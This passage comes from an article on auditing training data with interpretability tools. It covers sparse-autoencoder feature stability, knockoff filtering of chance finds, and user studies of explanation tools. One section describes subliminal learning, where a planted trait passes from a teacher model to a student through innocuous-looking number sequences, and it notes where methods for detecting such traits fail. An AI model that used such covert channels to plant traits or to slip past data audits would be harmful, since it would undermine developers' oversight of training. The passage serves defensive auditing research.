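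The problem is less serious than the percentages suggest. Other work that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that different dictionaries cover similar spaces of activations, even when their individual features differ. Unstable features also seem to carry little information. Still, failing to find a fault with one dictionary is weak evidence that the data has none, so it is worth training a second.

### A hundred false finds

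Large dictionaries also make it easy to find faults that don't exist. If an auditor tests 10,000 features for a link with the label, and accepts any link that would arise by chance no more than 1% of the time, about 100 features will pass even when none has a real link. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would exclude nearly all of these, but the auditor would also miss many real faults whose link with the label is weak.

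Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes knockoffs, a method from statistics. For each feature, a computer generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link with the label beyond what they already explain. A classifier then trains on originals and copies together, and each feature gets the score

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

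If a feature adds nothing about the label, its copy is just as likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method looks for the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false finds that the user will accept. If 20 features score at least 0.2 and one scores −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 2/20, which is just acceptable for q = 10%.

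Enkhbayar applied this to a small language model and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. With q at 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 features, of which about 13 would be false on average. This guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real features, and the copies came from a bell-curve model, which poorly matches features that are zero most of the time. The 512 candidates were the most active of 32,768 features, so a feature for a rare mark would probably not have been among them. Some of the 75% of candidates that were not selected may have carried a relevant signal too weak to pass, although Enkhbayar concludes that they carry none.

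Knockoffs also can't distinguish faults from legitimate cues. A watermark that predicts "kingfisher" should pass along with the feature for blue feathers, and a person has to judge both. With plenty of data, a simpler way to remove chance finds is to test the 100 features again on fresh samples at the same 1% level. Only about one false find would survive, whereas requiring only the same sign on two halves of the data would let half of them through.

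### Traits that leave no visible trace

So far we have assumed that a person could recognise a fault in the data once a method pointed to it. Subliminal learning is a case where this assumption fails. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data never mentioned cats, but a "student" model fine-tuned on them sometimes developed the same obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and working cat puns into its answers.

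A person reading the numbers would learn nothing from them, and no single sequence is faulty. A feature that responded to these sequences would probably get a name like "lists of three-digit numbers". Blank and colleagues suspect that responses in Dolci carry traces of the model that wrote them. Those traces may be similar, although the responses are ordinary text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such effects before training. They run the untrained model on the dataset, record its activations at the last token of each sample, and average them. Then they ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activations:

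new activations = activations for the question + α × average for the dataset

If the model now names pandas more often, they predict that fine-tuning on the dataset will have the same effect. They tested this on four datasets that should favour a particular animal, place or leader, after people and language models had removed every sample that seemed related to it. These are the shares of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the favoured item:

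| Favoured item | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge predicted none of these changes, so the results for pandas and the UK are impressive. For Reagan, the predicted change was in the right direction but far too small. For New York, the prediction was wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the New York figure to 0.8%, so the drop had little to do with the planted preference, but a method that predicts behaviour should still have predicted it.

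The reported results are better than a user could expect, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α up to 8 and reported the best result, which someone who didn't already know the answer could not identify. In one test with Reagan, based on an average of only four samples, the predicted share was 15.6% with α at 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. Every sample in these datasets also came from the biased source, and a mixture with ordinary data would be harder to judge. The method applies only to the dataset as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which samples to remove.

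The method is roughly 4 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on the panda data took only 42 minutes on one processor, so a developer with a dataset of that size could just train the model and test it.

A more basic objection is that someone must know what to ask. The test for pandas was a question about the model's favourite animal, and a developer who doesn't suspect a preference about animals has no reason to ask it. Asking thousands of varied questions would help, but some of the answers would shift by chance, which would again produce false finds.

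If subliminal learning depends on LoRA, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* indicates, the danger may be narrower than it first appeared. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights instead of the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for all four preference datasets, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would have passed on the same preferences.

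### Do people find more with these tools?

Adebayo and colleagues come closest to testing this, although they measured whether people trusted a faulty network, and not whether they found the fault. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants learned beforehand what kinds of artificial marks might be present. These are the median ratings:

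| Tool | Clean network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty network. But people with concept scores or attribution maps rated it one point lower than the clean one, while people without a tool rated the two the same, so the tools may have raised some doubt. Only people with both the warning and the concept scores rated the faulty network below the midpoint, which suggests that concepts are better for confirming a suspicion than for creating one.

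In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, 125 people with little knowledge of machine learning tried to predict which of four scenes a network would choose. Those given explanations made of eight concepts were right 65% of the time, and those given ten example pictures per class were right 60%. If the groups were the same size, chance could easily produce a five-point gap. The group with examples took 12 seconds per picture, compared with 17 for the group with explanations.

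Participants recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when the list had eight entries, but 57% when it had 32, and they took 46 seconds over each picture. Most participants preferred lists of 8 to 32 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues' analysis of Dolci has 814 feature clusters, so an auditor relies heavily on the ranking placing an unsuspected fault near the top.
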